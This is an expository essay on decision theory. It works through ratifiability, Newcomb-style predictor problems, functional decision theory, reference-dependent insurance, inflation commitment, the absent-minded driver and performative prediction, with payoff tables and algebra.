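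Harper uses mixtures to answer an objection by Reed Richter. Two partners choose between two options, and each expects the other to choose as he does. They get 10 each if both take the first option, 100 each if they choose differently, and lose 1,000 each if both take the second. Richter thought that one should obviously take the first option, but that choice is not self-consistent. If both partners instead take it with probability 0.924, drawing independently, they average 16.8 each. That policy is self-consistent and has the highest diagonal payoff, though there is about a 0.6% chance that both lose 1,000.

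### Several self-consistent choices

The philosophers Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden distinguish self-frustrating decisions, such as Death in Damascus, from self-reinforcing ones, where deciding on an act makes that act look better. The fixed-point rule can give too many answers in self-reinforcing decisions.

Bell and colleagues describe an agent playing a coordination game with an opponent who draws an action from the same policy. Each player gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if they differ. Always choosing a is self-consistent, and so is always choosing b. Choosing a with probability 1/3 is also self-consistent, because both actions then have an expected payoff of 2/3. The payoffs are again symmetric, but the self-consistent mixture now gives the lowest expected payoff on the diagonal, where both players use the same policy, instead of the highest.

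An agent's existing beliefs can lead it to a poor choice. In Skyrms's Nice Demon problem, a demon predicts which of two acts the agent will take. It pays 1 if the agent takes the first act as predicted, 2 if the agent takes the second as predicted, and nothing if the prediction is wrong. Both acts are ratifiable. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the demon predicted the first. By its present beliefs, the first act is worth 0.9 and the second 0.2, so Harper's rule selects the first. An agent that maximises the diagonal payoffs, which are 1 and 2, takes the second.

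The answer also depends on which options are available, as in Skyrms's shell game, which Harper discusses. A predictor puts money under three shells according to which one he expects the player to pick.

| | Predictor expected shell 1 | Predictor expected shell 2 | Predictor expected shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player picks shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Player picks shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $200 |
| Player picks shell 3 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

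Among the three single actions, only shell 1 is self-consistent, and it pays ten cents. Picking shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3 is also self-consistent if the predictor's guesses follow the same probabilities, and it pays $73.33 on average. Harper considers this mixture the intuitively rational choice. The diagonal maximum is higher, at about $82.59, and comes from picking shell 2 roughly 48% of the time and shell 3 roughly 52%.

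### When a self-consistent choice must exist

With two actions and continuous payoffs, there is always at least one self-consistent policy. Let D(q) be the payoff of the first action minus the payoff of the second when others expect the first with probability q. If D(0) is zero or negative, taking the second action for certain is self-consistent, and if D(1) is zero or positive, taking the first for certain is self-consistent. Otherwise, D is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Because D is continuous, it is zero at some q in between, where both actions are equally good and the mixture q is therefore a best response to itself. In the asymmetric Death in Damascus, D(q) = 10 − 15q, which is zero at q = 2/3. In the version of Newcomb's problem from Bell and colleagues, with one-boxing as the first action, D(q) is always −5, so only two-boxing is self-consistent.

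Bell and colleagues use a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1941 to show that a self-consistent policy exists for any finite number of actions. The theorem applies to a closed and bounded set that is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If each point is assigned a non-empty convex subset of that set, and these subsets vary without sudden gaps, then some point belongs to its own subset. The mixtures of a finite list of actions form such a set, and each expected mixture can be assigned the mixtures that are best responses to it. These best responses form a convex subset because a mixture of two best responses is also a best response, and continuous payoffs rule out sudden gaps. Some mixture is therefore a best response to itself, which makes it a self-consistent policy.

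Without continuity, there may be no such policy. Suppose that Death always goes to the city where the man is more likely to be, and to Damascus if the chances are equal. If the man's probability q of going to Aleppo is at most one half, his best response is to go there for certain. If q is above one half, his best response is to stay in Damascus for certain. So no value of q is a best response to itself. The diagonal payoff still has a maximum of 5, which the man gets by tossing a fair coin. In the discontinuous Newcomb's problem, by contrast, two-boxing was self-consistent but the diagonal payoff had no maximum.

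Bell and colleagues expect continuity in many realistic cases. A predictor that cannot read an agent's exact probabilities can estimate them by sampling, and its response then changes gradually as those probabilities change. If Death observed three simulated draws from the man's policy and went to the city that came up more often, a fair coin would be self-consistent again.

Philosophers disagree about what an agent should do when no option is ratifiable. Harper regards such cases as pathological and is content for the theory to recommend nothing. Skyrms suggests that an agent that recognises the situation may as well take the act that currently looks best, even though it expects to regret it. Schwarz considers a theory that recommends nothing defective, because he wants instructions for building an ideal agent. He imagines that Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but that Death's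 sister will kill the man if he ends up unsure what he will do. The man should surely pick a city, though neither is ratifiable.

### Dominance and rewarded irrationality

Newcomb's problem is harder for the fixed-point rule than these cases, because there the rule gives a single clear answer that earns less than the alternative. Defenders of two-boxing appeal to dominance, arguing that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this remains true even if the prediction is certain to be right. The one-boxer then gets $1 million but would still have done better by taking both boxes.

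Critics of two-boxing mainly object by asking its defenders why they are not rich. *Richness and rationality* (2018) presents the argument that causal decision theory leads agents to decisions that foreseeably leave them worse off than agents who decide differently. Causal decision theorists answer that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case in which the predictor rewards irrationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they can add that a person who expects to face the problem should cultivate a disposition to one-box, because the disposition will influence the prediction, although one-boxing remains irrational once the boxes are in place. On this view, one chooses a disposition by its diagonal payoff and an act by comparing payoffs within a single column of the table. The answer is consistent, but it implies that a rational person should prepare to act irrationally.

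The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports recent arguments that don't depend on intuitions about the boxes. Andrew Bacon (2022) shows that only causal decision theory maximises the expectation of what he calls actual value, which he takes to be the basic guide to action. Nielsen (2024) shows that only causal decision theory respects the value of information. Opponents have to reject one of the premises or accept that their own theory lacks these properties.

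Skyrms's result about self-knowledge suggests that the conflict may not arise for some agents. An agent that knows it will take the causally best act, and knows how it breaks ties, is already certain that it will two-box. It therefore gives one-boxing a probability of zero, and evidential decision theory has no defined value for one-boxing to compare with the value of two-boxing. Other philosophers look for agreement between the theories in the process of deliberation. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) extends one such account, by Simon Huttegger, to problems in which the decision is unstable.

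### The argument from results

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) look for cases with less disputed answers because they regard intuitions about Newcomb's problem as too divided to settle anything. In their version, Death can foresee any coin toss the man makes in his head. In a case they take from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, the man values his life at $1,000 and can pay $1 for a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. He dies if he doesn't buy the coin, while buying it gives him an even chance of surviving, which is worth $499 after the price.

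A causal decision theorist of the kind Soares and Levinstein discuss doesn't buy the coin. Death is already in one of the two cities, so whatever the man believes about Death's location, at least one city gives him an even or better chance of survival, worth at least $500, without paying for the coin. This calculation treats Death's location as independent of the man's choice, though he knows that he will die if he chooses without the coin. Soares and Levinstein doubt that even committed causal decision theorists would refuse the coin in practice.

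Their next case adds a third destination, Mount Olympus. The man would enjoy talking with the gods after dying there, but the climb is expensive.

| | Death expected Aleppo | Death expected Damascus | Death expected Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man goes to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Man stays in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Man climbs Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

In every column, both cities yield more than Olympus, so the dominance argument rules out climbing Olympus. Along the diagonal, the cities yield 0 and Olympus yields 500. An agent that follows evidential or functional decision theory climbs and gets 500, while the causal agent dies in one of the cities and gets 0. The case shows how much an agent can lose by following dominance when the predictor is perfect. It will not persuade someone who already accepts dominance in Newcomb's problem, because the two problems have the same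 structure.

### Unstable decisions without a predictor

Andy Egan published another group of counterexamples to causal decision theory in 2007. In the best known, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. The agent would like to live in a world without psychopaths and is confident that it isn't a psychopath itself, so by its present beliefs it should press. But it also believes that only a psychopath would press the button, and it strongly prefers a world with psychopaths to dying. After deciding to press, it would expect to die. Ratifiability therefore rules out pressing, which most people consider the right verdict. But refraining is not ratifiable either, because an agent that has decided to refrain can again be confident that it is not a psychopath, which makes pressing look attractive.

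In a related case, an agent can shoot a tyrant, for a payoff of 10 if it hits, −30 if it misses and 0 if it doesn't shoot. A fifth of the population have a brain lesion that makes their hands shake, so they always miss, while everyone else always hits. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, compared with 10% of the others. If the agent uses the population rate of the lesion, the expected payoff of shooting is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. Once it has decided to shoot, however, the probability that it has the lesion is two thirds, and the expected payoff of shooting is −16.7. If it has decided not to shoot, that probability is about 5%, and the expected payoff of shooting would be 7.9. Neither act is ratifiable, because whichever one the agent decides on, the other then has the higher expected payoff.

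At a lesion probability of 25%, shooting and refraining are both worth 0, so a causal agent can settle on a mixture of the two that produces this probability. Soares and Levinstein object that if the lesion and shooting go together almost perfectly, the agent shoots a quarter of the time and gets −7.5 on average, but would get 0 by never shooting.

In the version of the problem that Soares and Levinstein work out, the lesion sometimes overrides the agent's reasoning. Their own theory, functional decision theory, considers only the cases in which its output makes a difference, and in those cases it recommends shooting. They grant that agents who shoot may end up worse off on average than those who don't, but they attribute this to factors that the theory's output cannot affect. Causal decision theorists defend two-boxing in much the same way, so comparing average results cannot settle the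 dispute until both sides agree on which results count.

Evidential and functional decision theorists disagree about this. In Soares and Levinstein's blackmail case, an honest and accurate predictor sends a homeowner a letter only if she has no termites and will pay him $1,000, or has termites and will not pay. If she receives the letter and pays, she can infer that her house is free of the termites that would have cost her $1,000,000. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends paying. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because paying does not affect whether she has termites, and a policy of refusing changes only the circumstances in which she gets the letter. In the notation with two places, the theories disagree about which correlations with an act belong in the second place.

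### A causal decision theorist who one-boxes

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) came to defend one-boxing, after defending two-boxing since 1976. In 1977 he had stated the principle that a decision model should contain no probabilities for the agent's own acts, which Levi later summed up in his remark about deliberation and prediction. Spohn argued that the agent forms an intention from its beliefs and desires, and only afterwards acquires a belief about what it will do. That belief plays no part in the decision, so the act has no causes within the model. Anything the act doesn't influence, including the prediction, is then statistically independent of it, and two-boxing is the best choice.

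Spohn now thinks that this leaves out the decision itself, a mental state that comes before the act and can have effects of its own. He illustrates this with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 for intending at midnight to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness and no lasting harm. A brain scan will verify the intention, and the money doesn't depend on drinking the toxin. A person who puts off the decision until noon has no reason to drink. But if the person decides before midnight to drink, and treats the question as closed, that decision causes both the scan result and the drinking. The money outweighs the sickness, so Spohn concludes that the person should decide to drink and then do so.

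Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. If the agent's decision causes both the prediction and the act, an ordinary causal calculation favours one-boxing. But he does not count every correlation as a reason to act. If a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless, he sees no point in abstaining. If the desire itself caused cancer, a rational person would not have the desire and would not smoke.

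The argument is strongest for the toxin case, where the scientist explicitly asks for an early decision. In Newcomb's problem, the agent may first hear of the boxes after the predictor has filled them, and under Neal's conditions its deliberation then has no effect on their contents. Spohn replies that the agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along, and that deliberation reveals this commitment. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. Jeffrey similarly observed that a smoker who believes in such a gene is discovering how his mind is already made up more than making it up, but he used this to question whether problems of this kind are decisions at all.

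### Schwarz's objections to functional decision theory

Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that choosing by the results of a policy leads to absurd acts in particular situations. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to ruin someone unless the victim makes a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts reactions very reliably but not perfectly, and the victim will never face such a threat again. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because blackmailers tend to leave alone people who would refuse. Schwarz answers that the victim is already facing blackmail and that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

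He also questions whether followers of functional decision theory do better. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, anyone who sees $1 million can get another $1,000 by taking both. Causal decision theory therefore does better when we compare people who face the same boxes, but functional decision theory does better when we also count how much more often its followers see a full box.

Schwarz describes a case where he thinks even the wider comparison fails. A man would be miserable as a father, but he believes his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so it recommends that he have a child, even though this would make him miserable.

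Schwarz suggests that designers change what an agent cares about instead of how it decides. A proud person who would rather be ruined than submit has an ordinary reason to refuse blackmail. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that problem practically never arises in the real world. Bell and colleagues think related problems are common, and one of their examples is a self-driving car that other drivers learn to exploit.

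A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that the cases where functional decision theory does worse are impossible if the predictor is perfect, and less common than the favourable cases if it is not. Schwarz said he had imperfect predictors in mind. He agreed that selfish followers of functional decision theory often do better on average across a population, but he preferred to test a theory on a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. He admitted that he could not prove his test was better.

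Another reply, from the forum LessWrong, disputes that the victim is already facing blackmail. To predict how someone will react, a blackmailer must consider a hypothetical version of that person who has received the threat. The person deciding might be this hypothetical version, in which case refusing prevents the real threat. Schwarz responded that he is sure he is real, that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical, and that he had found no argument that the hypothetical version should matter to a rational choice.

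## Three worked models: insurance, inflation and a forgetful driver

Philosophers disagree about which of the two rules is rational. Economists often use both, depending on when the agent chooses. If the agent can bind itself before the expectation forms, which economists call commitment, it should maximise the diagonal payoff, because its choice then determines the expectation too. Under discretion, the agent chooses after the expectation has formed and can only respond to it, and people who foresee that response will expect a self-consistent choice.

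### Insurance against a foreseeable loss

A woman has a 50% chance of losing $100 and can buy full insurance. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, her payoff is the change in her wealth plus a term for gains and losses relative to what she expected. In this example, each dollar of gain adds 1 to that term and each dollar of loss subtracts 2. If she expected an uncertain outcome, she compares the actual outcome with each one she thought possible and weights each comparison by the probability of that possible outcome.

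If she expects to insure for $55 and does so, she feels no gain or loss, and her payoff is −55. If she expects to take the risk and does so, she loses $50 on average. There is also a one in four chance that she loses nothing and compares this with a loss of $100, and a one in four chance of the reverse. Her payoff is therefore

−50 + ¼ × 100 − ¼ × 200 = −75.

She can also depart from her plan. If she expected to pay $55 and keeps the money instead, she is either $55 better off than expected, for a payoff of 55, or $45 worse off, for a payoff of −100 − 90 = −190. The average is −67.50. The same method gives the remaining payoffs, including those for a premium of $70.

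| Premium and choice | She expected to insure | She expected to take the risk |
|---|---|---|
| $55, insures | −55 | −87.50 |
| $55, takes the risk | −67.50 | −75 |
| $70, insures | −70 | −125 |
| $70, takes the risk | −45 | −75 |

Kőszegi and Rabin define three kinds of personal equilibrium:

- An unacclimating personal equilibrium (UPE) is a self-consistent choice.
- A preferred personal equilibrium (PPE) is the UPE with the highest diagonal payoff.
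- A choice-acclimating personal equilibrium (CPE) has the highest diagonal payoff of all the available choices, whether or not it is self-consistent.

At a premium of $55, both choices are self-consistent. If a woman expects to insure, her payoff is −55 from insuring and −67.50 from taking the risk. If she expects to take the risk, her payoff is −75 from taking it and −87.50 from insuring. When her choice matches her expectation, insuring gives the higher payoff (−55 rather than −75), so it is both the preferred personal equilibrium (PPE) and the choice-acclimating personal equilibrium (CPE).

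At a premium of $70, insuring still has the higher diagonal payoff, −70 against −75, so it remains the CPE. But a woman who expects to insure would now do better by skipping the premium, which gives her −45. She can foresee this, so she cannot expect to insure. Taking the risk is the only UPE and therefore also the PPE, and she ends up with −75.

The formulas behind the table show where the two rules differ. For a premium P, insuring is self-consistent if −P is at least 1.5P − 150, which means a premium of $60 or less. Taking the risk is self-consistent if −75 is at least 50 − 2.5P, which means a premium of $50 or more.

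| Premium | UPE | PPE | CPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | Insure | Insure | Insure |
| $50 to $60 | Either | Insure | Insure |
| Over $60 and under $75 | Take the risk | Take the risk | Insure |
| Over $75 | Take the risk | Take the risk | Take the risk |

Tossing a coin does not help her in the disputed range. At $70, if she correctly expects to insure with probability one half, her payoff is −78.75, which is worse than under either plan because the coin toss adds risk.

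In his lecture slides *Expectations-Based Reference Points*, Sarver (2024) describes self-consistency as a constraint on the plans a person can make, since it identifies the plans she would carry out but does not rank them. The PPE is then the best plan that satisfies the constraint, and the CPE is the best plan for someone who can remove the constraint by committing early. Kőszegi and Rabin similarly insist that the concepts do not represent different tastes. Expecting to take the risk and then taking it is worth −75 to the woman under all of them.

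### When each equilibrium applies

UPE and PPE apply when a person anticipates the decision but cannot commit to it until shortly before the outcome. Kőszegi and Rabin's example is insurance on a rented car or a pair of skis. CPE applies when she commits long before the outcome and has time to get used to her choice, which they think is the case for most insurance. None of the three applies to a complete surprise. A woman who expected to keep all her money and suddenly learns of the risk has a utility of −165 from paying $55 for insurance and −150 from going uninsured, so she doesn't insure.

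The theory does not specify how long a new belief takes to become the reference point, which Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge as a weakness. In the example, whether a woman facing a $70 premium buys insurance depends on this unknown delay. Kőszegi and Rabin reply that the right concept is usually obvious, and that people's choices can reveal it when it isn't.

Kőszegi and Rabin cite Justin Sydnor's data on homeowners, who typically paid about $100 a year to lower their deductible from $1,000 to $500. With a 5% yearly chance of a claim, the extra cover was worth only $25 on average, yet most bought it. A model that penalises expected risk explains part of this. With the weights used here, early commitment raises the value of the cover to $48.75, still less than half its price. Losses would have to count more than four times as much as gains to justify the purchase. Kőszegi and Rabin expect their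 model to fail for insurance against unlikely losses, because it uses the actual probabilities and people tend to exaggerate small ones.

Oddly, the diagonal rule in this model can also lead people to refuse a free lottery ticket. If losses counted three times as much as gains, a free ticket with a 10% chance of winning $100 would have a diagonal payoff of −8, because the hope of winning makes the likely disappointment hurt. A person who could commit in advance would refuse it. Refusing is not self-consistent, however, since someone who expected nothing would gladly accept. Sarver shows that such refusals can occur only if losses count more than twice as much as gains. Kőszegi and Rabin defend the prediction with an example from psychology, in which a slim chance of release makes a prisoner more miserable. They also grant that people may take the ticket because they don't foresee how much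 the hope will hurt them.

Without risk, the two rules agree much more closely. Sarver considers a shopper who values a pair of shoes at $100 and knows the price. If gains count once and losses twice, buying is self-consistent up to a price of $150, because a shopper who expected the shoes would feel their absence as a loss. Not buying is self-consistent from about $67 upwards. The diagonal payoff of buying is $100 minus the price, so under both the PPE and the CPE she buys below $100 and doesn't buy above it. Paying $120 is self-consistent for a shopper who expected to buy, but she would have been better off expecting not to.

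### Whether a personal equilibrium exists

When there are two options, at least one is always self-consistent in this model. Sarver states the reason as a theorem for gains and losses with constant weights. If a person who planned on one option would do at least as well by switching to a second with different possible outcomes, she strictly prefers the second option once she has planned on it. Expecting an option makes it more attractive, the opposite of what happens in Death in Damascus.

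An investor who trades repeatedly has infinitely many possible strategies, so we learn little about her by comparing two options. Carassus and Rásonyi (2025), in *On the existence of personal equilibria*, prove that personal equilibria, including a preferred one, exist for such an investor. Earlier work had covered single-period markets and complete markets, in which traders can reproduce any payoff by buying and selling, but real markets are mostly incomplete and have many periods. The investor compares her final wealth with an independent random amount that has the same probabilities. Carassus and Rásonyi show that her best strategy depends continuously on past events and then apply Schauder's fixed-point theorem, which is used for infinite-dimensional spaces as Kakutani's theorem is used for finite lists of actions.

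The proof requires a smooth gain-loss function, but the one in the insurance example has a kink at zero, where the weight jumps from 1 to 2. Carassus and Rásonyi leave kinked functions to future research. They also don't know whether the preferred equilibrium is unique. Their theorem shows that such an equilibrium can exist in realistic markets, but it does not show that the investor's equilibrium is near her diagonal maximum.

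### Inflation and the central bank

The person who chooses also holds the expectation in the insurance model, but in the standard model of inflation the public holds it. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in 1977 that a government that always does what is best from now on can do worse than one that follows a fixed rule. In one of their examples, the government wants nobody to build on a flood plain and says it will not pay for dams. People build there anyway because they foresee that once the houses are up, dams will be worth their cost and the government will pay for them.

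Robert Barro and David Gordon applied the argument to monetary policy in 1983, in a form that takes only a few lines of algebra. Let π be the inflation rate in percent and e the rate that the public expected. The central bank's loss is

π²/2 − b(π − e).

The first part is the harm from inflation, which grows faster than inflation itself. The second is the benefit of surprise inflation. Firms and workers agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper relative to what firms sell, and firms hire more people. The number b measures how much the bank values each percentage point of surprise.

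The bank's payoff is V(π, e) = b(π − e) − π²/2. With e fixed, a small increase in inflation adds a gain of b and a loss of π per unit, so the bank's best response is π = b whatever the public expected. The public can work this out, so it expects b. There is then no surprise and no extra employment, and the bank loses b²/2.

A bank that can commit to an inflation rate makes e equal to π. The surprise term is then zero, so the diagonal payoff is −π²/2 and the best inflation rate is zero. With b = 2, discretion gives 2% inflation and a loss of 2, while commitment gives zero inflation and no loss.

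| | Public expected 0% | Public expected 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Bank chooses 0% | 0 | −4 |
| Bank chooses 2% | 2 | −2 |

This is Newcomb's problem on a different scale. Multiplying every payoff by 2.5 and adding 10 gives exactly the table that Bell and colleagues use, with zero inflation as one-boxing and 2% as two-boxing. Inflation of 2% is better for the bank whatever the public expects, but zero is better when the public predicts correctly. To act as the predictor, the public only has to know what the bank wants.

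Announcing a target of zero does not solve the problem, because if the public believed the bank, the bank would gain 2 by breaking its word. Nor is it enough for the bank to choose zero because it sees that surprises fail on average. If the public still expects 2%, inflation will be lower than expected and the bank's payoff will be −4 instead of −2. Restraint helps the bank only if the public anticipates it. Economists therefore mostly use the model to draw conclusions about institutions, whereas philosophers use Newcomb's problem to draw conclusions about rationality.

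A legislature could, for instance, charge the bank's governor b for every point of inflation. This cancels the benefit of surprise inflation when he chooses, so his best response becomes zero inflation. Like Schwarz's proud victim of blackmail, the governor then behaves well under the ordinary rule because what he cares about has changed.

Barro and Gordon also studied reputation. Suppose that after any broken promise the public expects inflation of b for a year, and that the bank values next year's payoffs at a fraction δ of this year's. With b = 2 and δ = 0.9, breaking a promise of zero gains 2 now and costs 2 next year, which is worth only 1.8 today, so the bank would break it. It would keep a promise of slightly higher inflation, because the temptation is smaller. The lowest rate it would stick to is

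b(1 − δ)/(1 + δ),

or about 0.11% here. Reputation thus recovers nearly all of the benefit of commitment, provided the bank is patient and the public reacts as described. A governor in his last year in office has no future to protect and would choose 2%.

### A driver who forgets the junctions

In both models so far, the agent is worse off when it cannot commit. In the third model, the second argument of the payoff function is the agent's own behaviour at another moment, and nobody predicts the agent.

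In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. The second highway exit takes him home, for a payoff of 4. The first leads to a dangerous area, for a payoff of 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, for a payoff of 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. An organisation faces the same problem when it must give identical instructions to people who act one after another and cannot communicate.

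If the driver can't randomise, his best plan is to continue at every junction and end up at the motel. But when he reaches a junction, knowing this plan, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, so leaving now seems worth 2 on average, more than the motel. Yet if he is the sort of driver who leaves, he must be at the first junction, where he should continue, so neither action is self-consistent.

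Now let him continue with probability p at each junction. He reaches the motel with probability p² and home with probability p(1 − p), so the plan is worth

p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this function is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The driver's best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, which gives him an expected payoff of 4/3, compared with 1.25 from tossing a fair coin. This plan maximizes the diagonal payoff because the same p applies at each junction.

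### The same answer on the road

The driver can also apply the fixed-point rule when he reaches a junction. Let q be the probability with which he expects to continue at the other junction. Every trip reaches the first junction and a fraction q of trips reach the second, so over many trips the first junction makes up a fraction 1/(1 + q) of his visits. With q = 2/3, he assigns probability 0.6 to being at the first junction.

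Leaving now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 if he is at the first junction, because he will leave at the second with probability 1/3 and otherwise reach the motel, and it is worth 1 if he is at the second. Its expected value is therefore 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, the same as leaving, so continuing with probability 2/3 is a best response to itself. For a smaller q he would rather continue, and for a larger q he would rather leave, so 2/3 is the only self-consistent probability.

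In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) conclude that the considerations at the planning and action stages differ, but that there is no paradox or inconsistency. They repeat in a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*, that the best decision at the planning stage is also optimal at the action stage.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) explain why in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. For any problem of this type, the slope of the plan's value with respect to the probability of an action equals the value of taking that action on the road, multiplied by the average number of visits per trip. For the driver, continuing beats leaving on the road by (4 − 6q)/(1 + q), and he makes 1 + q visits per trip on average. Multiplying the two gives 4 − 6q, the slope of the plan's value. The road calculation therefore tests whether a small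 change in the plan would improve it.

The best plan always passes this test, but a worse one may pass it too. If the payoffs are instead 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for the motel, the best plan is always to continue, which earns 2. But a driver who expects to leave at every junction knows that he is at the first. If he continued, he would expect to leave at the second and get 0, so he leaves and gets 1. His plan is self-consistent but earns half as much as the best plan. Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding the best plan is computationally hard in general, which is one reason to study plans that pass only the weaker test.

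### How the driver can get 4/9

Piccione and Rubinstein originally checked the plan in another way. Suppose the driver at a junction believes with probability α that he is at the first, and considers adopting a new p both here and at any later junction. He holds α fixed and maximises

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

With α = 0.6, the best p is 1/3, not 2/3, so he would want to change his plan. If his belief has to match his policy q, then α = 1/(1 + q) and the best p is (4 − 3q)/6, which equals q only when q = 4/9.

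That policy earns 1.19 per trip instead of 1.33. The calculation assumes the driver can change what he will do at a later junction while his belief about where he is still reflects what he did at an earlier one. But he reasons identically at both, so if he changes his policy at the later junction, he would also have changed it at the earlier one. If he switched to continuing with probability 1/3 at every junction, he would average 1 per trip, the same as driving straight to the motel.

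Other combinations of belief and control give further answers. If the driver recalculates his belief for every p he considers and maximises his average payoff per visit to a junction, he chooses p ≈ 0.53, because trips that reach both junctions count twice. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern observed that the driver would think 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip while at the bar, but would refuse it at the first junction, where he values the trip at 1.6. The same double counting explains this change.

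The driver could instead count each trip once and divide its probability equally among the junctions it passes. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider this way of forming beliefs reasonable, though they show it can lead an agent to accept bets that lose money on average.

| How he forms his belief | Where he assumes his choice applies | Probability of continuing | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
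| By visits | This junction only | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| By visits, held fixed | This junction and later ones | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| By visits, recalculated for each p | Both junctions | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| By trips | This junction only | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| By trips | Both junctions | 2/3 | 1.33 |

The driver finds the best plan in two of the five combinations, either by counting visits and treating his choice as a single act or by counting trips and treating it as a policy for the whole journey. Tewolde and colleagues associate the single act with causal decision theory and the policy with evidential decision theory, so followers of either theory can reach 2/3 if they use the matching way of counting.

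Piccione and Rubinstein did not accept that this settled the matter. In *The Absent-Minded Driver’s Paradox* (1997), they report that four of the replies to their article reached 2/3, each with different assumptions about what the driver controls. They ask why he should believe that he will change his mind only once when he will face identical circumstances later. They also imagine a program that computes his policy and then lets him replace it for the rest of the trip. If it recommended 2/3, he would sometimes calculate that he should replace it, and 4/9 is the only recommendation he would always keep. Their objection shows that the driver's reasoning depends on assumptions the story leaves open. But 4/9 has little to recommend it as a guide to action, since Piccione and Rubinstein themselves call commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

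### Why only the driver's rules agree

One of the replies, by Itzhak Gilboa, makes the comparison with the other models easy. Gilboa treats the driver as two agents, each equally likely to reach the first junction. If one continues with probability a and the other with probability e, their common payoff is

V(a, e) = 2a + 2e − 3ae.

Setting a = e gives the value of the plan, 4a − 3a². V is symmetric in a and e, and this makes the rules agree, as it did in the simpler versions of Death in Damascus. When both probabilities are 2/3, changing either one alone leaves the payoff at 4/3.

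The central bank's payoff has no such symmetry. It changes at the rate b − π as inflation rises and at the rate −b as expected inflation rises. At the self-consistent rate of 2%, these effects are zero and −2. The bank would gain by lowering inflation and expected inflation together, but under discretion it chooses only inflation. The insured woman is in the same position at a premium of $70. If she insures, having expected to do so raises her payoff from −125 to −70, but by the time she is at the counter, skipping the premium won't change what she expected.

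## Solving the fixed-point equation: iteration and its alternatives

The bank's inflation rate, the driver's chance of continuing and the price limits for insurance all came from a line or two of algebra. So an agent doesn't have to solve x = f(x) by iteration, which means starting from a guess and applying f repeatedly until the output stops changing. Iteration can fail on an equation that is easy to solve by other means, and for some fixed-point equations nobody knows a fast method.

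Machine-learning researchers have studied the question closely because many institutions carry out this iteration. For example, a bank uses a model to predict which borrowers will default. It charges the riskier ones more interest, which makes them more likely to default, and later retrains the model on the new records.

### Retraining as iteration

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo and colleagues write D(x) for the distribution of data once model x is in use. A loss ℓ(x; z) measures how badly model x does on a data point z. The performative risk of x is its average loss on data from D(x), which is the negative of the diagonal payoff. A performatively optimal model minimises this risk, while a performatively stable model has the lowest average loss on the distribution it produces, with that distribution held fixed.

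Repeated risk minimisation is the formal version of retraining. It starts from some model x₀ and computes

xₜ₊₁ = argmin over x of the average of ℓ(x; z), with z drawn from D(xₜ).

Each round finds the best model for the data that the previous model produced. This repeatedly applies the best-response function, so the sequence stops changing only at a stable model.

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, study a loss that is simple enough to work through by hand:

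ℓ(x; z) = x²/2 − xz.

Suppose the model is a single number x and the data respond to it by the rule z = 1 + Lx, where L is the strength of the response. For fixed data z, the loss is lowest at x = z, so retraining turns x into 1 + Lx.

| Round | L = 0.25 | L = −1 | L = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.3125 | 1 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 1.328 | 0 | 8.125 |
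| Stable model | 4/3 | 1/2 | −2 |

The last row comes from solving x = 1 + Lx, which gives x = 1/(1 − L). Retraining approaches this solution when L = 0.25, alternates between 0 and 1 forever when L = −1, and moves further from the solution every round when L = 1.5. The formula gives the stable model directly even in the last two cases. Only L = 1 has no solution, because x can't equal 1 + x.

To find the optimal model, one puts the response into the loss before minimising. The performative risk is

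x²/2 − x(1 + Lx) = (1/2 − L)x² − x.

With L = 0.25, the loss is lowest at x = 2, where it is −1. The stable model, x = 4/3, has a higher loss of −0.889. Retraining would still move away from x = 2, because that model produces the data z = 1.5, and the best model for those data is x = 1.5.

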